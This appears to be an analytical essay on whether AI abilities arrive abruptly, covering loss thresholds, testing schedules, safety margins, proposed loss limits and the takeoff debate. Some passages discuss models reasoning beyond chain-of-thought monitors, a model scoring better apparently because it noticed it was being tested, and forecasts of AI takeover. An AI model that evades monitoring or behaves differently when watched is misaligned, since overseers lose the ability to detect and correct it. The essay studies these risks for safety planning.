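Mathematics is the best candidate for such a jump. A few years before 2026, language models made mistakes in school arithmetic. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the result. In December, Techkoll reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which states that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly.

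An open problem is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, since a proof with one unrepairable gap does not settle the question and gets no partial credit. Open problems are also an unusual test because they exclude everything mathematicians have already solved. A model could improve steadily from school exercises to doctoral work and still score zero. Its score would start to rise once it passed the level at which human experts get stuck, even though nothing special had happened to the model at that point.

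Long proofs also combine many skills and steps, so small gains in each multiply. Small changes in loss per token compound too. The loss on OpenAI's code fell by 0.143 per token between GPT-4o's base model and GPT-6.2 Astra's, which makes the average 100-token passage about 1.6 million (e^14.3) times as probable. This ratio is not a success rate, since it applies to one particular text and a valid proof can be written in many ways.

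Effort increased at the same time. Developers pointed their strongest models at famous problems and let them make many long attempts, and in Alpöge's case a mathematician guided the approach for much of the way. Repeated attempts are especially useful in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof and pick out the one that works. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

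| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |

A model that is 100 times as likely to succeed on each attempt, and gets ten times as many attempts, goes from almost certain failure to probable success. Neither change alone would have been enough. On a chart of solved problems against loss, the whole gain would appear to come from the improvement in the model.

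The 0.76 threshold is somewhat suspect because Pachocki named it only after a model with that loss had produced major results. The true threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere between 0.76 and the loss of the best earlier model that failed on the same problems. With 13 models and a long list of abilities, some ability will always seem to arrive at each new low in loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

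The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is better in one respect, because Pachocki published it beforehand. But it doesn't specify which abilities to expect at that loss, and nobody can yet name them, so almost any impressive new result in that range could count as a success.

All-or-nothing scoring, composed skills, greater effort and faster progress each fit what happened in mathematics, and all four explanations could be true at once. None requires a special change inside the model at a loss of 0.76. OpenAI and Anthropic could test these explanations by giving the same problems to their older models, which finished training before the proofs appeared and so cannot have memorized them.

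| Explanation | Expected result with older models |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Rare successes, at a rate that rises smoothly as loss falls |
| Composed skills | More and more of the separate steps proved, but almost never all of them |
| Greater effort | Results close to the new model's when the budget is equal |
| Faster progress | A gradual rise against loss, but a steep one against dates |
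| A new ability at a certain loss | Failure even on the separate steps, with any number of attempts |

Such a test needs records of failed attempts as well as successes. If a company publishes only the problems its models solved, readers can't calculate the success rate. The test also needs a fixed list of problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones the models can solve.

### From loss to calendar time

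Faster progress can make any gradual gain look abrupt. If success on a task depends only on loss, the time it takes to go from rare to reliable is the drop in loss required divided by the rate at which loss falls. The table uses METR's two rates for OpenAI.

| Fall in loss needed for the climb | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.03 | 16 months | 10 weeks |
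| 0.06 | 2.7 years | 5 months |
| 0.10 | 4.5 years | 8 months |

An ability might climb from 10 to 90 percent success while loss falls by 0.06. If loss fell at the old rate, a company that released a model every three months would release about ten during the climb, and outsiders would see gradual improvement. At the new rate, it would release one or two, and the ability would seem to appear from one model to the next, even though the curve of success against loss is the same in both cases.

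The same arithmetic gives a rough date for when the loss would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.732 in November 2026, a fall of 0.156 a year would bring it to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four, or between February and March 2027. At the earlier rate, reaching the range would take between one and a half and two and a half years. These dates are unreliable because they extend a straight line through so few models. Base models also come out in steps, so the loss could stay where it is for months and then drop through most of the range at once.

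Loss is only one factor in capability, as the reasoning models showed. An ability that depends mostly on reinforcement learning could improve quickly while loss stays flat, and a chart of loss would not show the improvement.

### The contribution of AI to its own development

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, which could explain some of the recent speed of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential information to examine this. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential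 RSI in 2027* (2026), the broader estimate is that progress has been roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

This does not necessarily conflict with METR's finding that the general indexes show no break in early 2026. The assessment covers a single company, includes unreleased models, and dates the change several months earlier.

A rival explanation is that models got larger. During the same period, Anthropic introduced its Mythos family, which is larger than the earlier Opus models. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matches the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay agrees that the slope changed too. A one-time gain from a larger model would not repeat until the next increase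 in size, while a steeper slope would keep shortening the time new abilities take to arrive.

Outsiders cannot decide between them from the published material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain about how to combine it. These analyses include no comparable outside assessment of OpenAI, whose loss accelerated more sharply, so how much AI contributed to its pretraining advances is still an open question.

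## Testing schedules and capability limits: how much warning they give

Faster progress leaves developers and regulators less time to act on a test result. Warning time starts when testers could first detect a dangerous ability and ends when the ability can do serious harm. The usable part of that time depends on the gap between the alarm level (the score that prompts action) and the danger level, how fast models cross that gap, and how often anyone tests them.

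If models take G months to go from the alarm level to the danger level, and tests are T months apart, the first alarm may be up to T months late. The usable warning is therefore between G − T and G months. If T is larger than G, models can pass both levels between two tests.

METR's time horizon, which doubles about every 3.6 months, grows 3.2-fold between tests six months apart and 1.8-fold between tests three months apart. At that rate, the warning is:

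| Danger level relative to alarm level | Months to cross the gap | Warning with tests every 6 months | Warning with tests every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 | 0 to 3.6 months | 0.6 to 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 | 1.2 to 7.2 months | 4.2 to 7.2 months |
| 10 times | 12 | 6 to 12 months | 9 to 12 months |

With a twofold gap and tests every six months, there is a 40 percent chance that the first alarm comes only after models have reached the danger level. Even daily tests would give no more than 3.6 months of warning. If a developer needs five months to build safeguards, only the tenfold gap always gives enough time. The drawback of a wide gap is that the developer has to act on models that are still far from dangerous.

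Progress can speed up after someone has chosen the gap. After the 90 percent acceleration described in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a gap that used to give a year's warning would have given just over six months. A shorter burst of progress can have the same effect. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic made at least half a year's usual progress in two months.

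Outside testers also start late if they have to wait for a release. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on the company's capability index. In early December, the strongest model the company had released was still Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. Time horizons can grow by half during a delay of only two months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

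### Testing triggers and safety margins

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in finetuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without later improvements in training methods. If a new method halves the compute required, the same amount of actual compute counts as twice as much effective compute.

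Anthropic aimed to set its alarm level at one-sixth of the effective compute of the danger level. In the worst case, one test comes just before the alarm level and the next at almost four times as much effective compute, when the danger level is about 1.5 times higher still. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would reach the danger level about two months after that second test, compared with about nine months after passing the alarm level.

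This works only if the ability shows up in tests at no more than a sixth of the compute at which it becomes dangerous. When Snell and colleagues used finetuning to forecast when models would do better than guessing, their lead was only a factor of 1.9 to 4.3 in compute.

The October 2024 version of the policy kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month one with six months' worth of improvements in finetuning and similar methods. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced risk reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months, and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally if safeguards are not ready. A calendar schedule gives less warning as progress speeds up, while one based on effective compute adjusts automatically, as long as developers can measure how much their methods have improved.

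The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version relies more on judgment about which models and updates need testing. It defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development.

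Either of two signs indicates the Critical level for AI self-improvement. The first is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The second is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. The second sign gives no advance warning, because several new generations would already exist by the time anyone could confirm it.

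OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), doubts that developers can always predict changes in capability. In *An Alien Mind*, he calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He proposes turning company frameworks into mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, allows for both gradual progress and surprises. Developers who sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They must also choose trigger points for lighter tests, based on factors such as time, compute or stage of development. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment and for tests that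 fail to reveal everything a model can do.

The code lets the developer decide the size of the margin. It generally requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. If safeguards take another three months to build, the margin has to cover nine months of progress, which at the current rate is a 5.7-fold increase in time horizon. The forecasts work best if progress is gradual. If an ability might improve abruptly, the developer would need a margin larger than the jump, and nobody can know the size of the jump beforehand.

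Some laws use raw compute to decide which developers have safety obligations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25, but better training methods would eventually let frontier developers stay below that too.

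### The proposal to limit loss

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" for development, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

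In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning, partly because models with better pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lower pretraining loss may therefore bring new abilities and also make them harder to monitor.

One advantage of basing limits on loss is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Loss has also remained usable for years, while new models quickly reach the top scores on ordinary benchmarks. Pachocki's main argument is that loss can warn of abilities nobody has thought to test. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

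But loss doesn't predict which abilities will appear, as Ganguli and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022. Predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, but the harm those models could do is hard to foresee because their specific abilities are unpredictable. A loss limit can be set without first naming the dangerous ability, but choosing the limit means guessing the loss at which models become dangerous.

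Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go, and that small improvements near the floor could bring large gains. On OpenAI's test code, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, and 60 percent if it is 0.66.

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication of the figures and called perplexity a natural basis for limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

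Loss doesn't reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound.

The second is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up very little. For example, they usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer close to the limit could change this step and recover the lost performance during reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so nothing would discourage this. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by making its product worse or lying about the results.

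In a footnote to *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov describes an extreme case in which a model never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test text that contains one, however capable it is otherwise.

Even honest developers would need a common unit. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this is easy. Davidmanheim also thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a developer deliberately sabotages it.

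Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and heavy training can amplify the effects of a single badly designed reward. In the company's automated audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior.

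OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with strong pretraining can reason without writing their thoughts down. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has published an experiment comparing the two risks at the same level of ability.

In Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models, index scores at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Gains that would otherwise take 12 months would then take 23 months, or between 16 and 34 given the uncertainty.

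Ivanov's estimate describes a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would probably shift money and researchers to reinforcement learning, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than Ivanov estimated.

A limit on finished models also lets unused research accumulate. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection and prefers limits on compute or delays before deployment. If methods improve for a year while a limit holds, the first model trained after it ends could include the whole year's gains. The limit would then have delayed those gains but also made them arrive all at once instead of gradually.

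Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of abilities measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At the current rate, time horizons grow by about 30 percent in six weeks.

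### What to test under each explanation

The right tests depend on why an ability might appear suddenly. If all-or-nothing scoring is hiding gradual progress, testers can get more warning from the models they already have by giving partial credit, measuring the probability of the right answer, or letting a model try many times. A model that fails 100 attempts in a row may still have a success rate of 3 percent. At that rate, someone who can recognize a correct result would have a 95 percent chance of getting one in another 100 attempts. Testers should therefore set the alarm level based on how many attempts a real attacker could make.

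Finer scoring would not help if the ability comes from a transition inside the model. When networks were trained on modular addition, the test loss stayed flat while the general method developed, and only internal progress measures showed the change. To detect such a transition, testers would need to save models at short intervals during training and examine their internals. Researchers have tested these signals mainly in small networks, so developers should not rely on them for warning, and it is safer to have safeguards ready before training starts. Developers also have a reason to test after every major change in the training algorithm, because in the perceptron with two-valued weights, a better algorithm can make the error drop to zero with the same model and data.

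Tests triggered by compute can miss changes in capability that occur when the training data crosses a threshold. In the in-context regression experiments, the number of different training tasks determined whether models of the same size memorized them or learned a general method. Developers should record the kinds of tasks in their training data and run new tests when they add many more, including tasks for reinforcement learning. The tests should use tasks unlike those in training, because a model that has only memorized would do well on familiar ones. Developers should also repeat the tests during training, since in-context learning can fade later.

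If a dangerous task combines several independent skills, testers can measure each skill separately and multiply the success rates to estimate how often a model would complete the whole task. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time at each of five skills would complete the task 8 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, it would complete the task 59 percent of the time. The separate scores show progress earlier and show which skill limits the model most.

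A person may be able to supply the skills the model lacks. If someone reliably handles two of the five steps, the weaker model's success rate rises from 8 to 22 percent, so testers should also measure what people can do with the model's help. KIberblick reports that on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark for coding agents, the best agents pass almost two-thirds of the individual tests but fully solve only 8 of 101 tasks.

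Chance mainly affects forecasts made from trial runs. If one training run in five acquires an ability, there is a 33 percent chance that none of five trial runs will acquire it. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes 14 runs, which developers can afford for small models but not for frontier models. A developer who has already trained a model needs to know only whether that model has the ability, not how often other runs would acquire it. But even if tests show that it lacks the ability, another run with the same recipe could still acquire it, so every new run needs its own tests.

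### The dispute over takeoff

AI researchers have also argued about whether takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would be abrupt or gradual. If it happens through many intermediate systems, people can test them and correct mistakes. A takeoff in one step may give no clear sign of danger until the first dangerous system exists.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the case for continuous progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicts that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within a single year. His main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at some task, someone will build one that is slightly worse, because many developers are competing and the slightly worse system is already valuable. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at AI research, and so at self-improvement, should come before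 an excellent one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sharper change. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) points to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to ape brains led to science and technology. It also compares AI research to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron sets off an average of 0.99 further neutrons but keeps growing if the average is 1.01. AI research could keep growing in the same way if each improvement made by AI led to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

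Christiano answered the argument from evolution by saying that natural selection was not optimizing for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could rise quickly once it became useful. AI developers work directly on useful abilities, so they should find the intermediate stages earlier. The reactor analogy is harder to dismiss, because the outcome changes abruptly even though the underlying quantity changes gradually. But growth just above the threshold is slow at first, so the analogy supports a sharp change in the trend better than a sudden jump in ability.

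Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions on which they disagreed, and one was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. The result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two, which is weak evidence about takeoff in general. It also shows that someone who expects continuous progress can still underestimate its speed.

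According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by late 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress soon and thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. In response to OpenAI's loss chart, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Both views are compatible with a smooth loss curve, because the curve doesn't show which abilities are coming or what they will let AI do.

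Gradual progress can be fast. Doubling world output in four years, the milestone in Christiano's 2018 prediction, would require growth of 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate. Time horizons are currently growing tenfold a year. Neither kind of growth requires a jump at any point.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach short timelines largely by extending gradual trends. From METR's assessment of Anthropic, they estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Extending recent progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, also gives a date before the end of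 2027.

In Christiano's view, weaker systems should show signs of danger before stronger ones can do serious harm, but those signs help only if developers test the systems often enough and respond in time. If Yudkowsky is right, weaker systems may show too few signs, and a developer who waits for them may stop too late.
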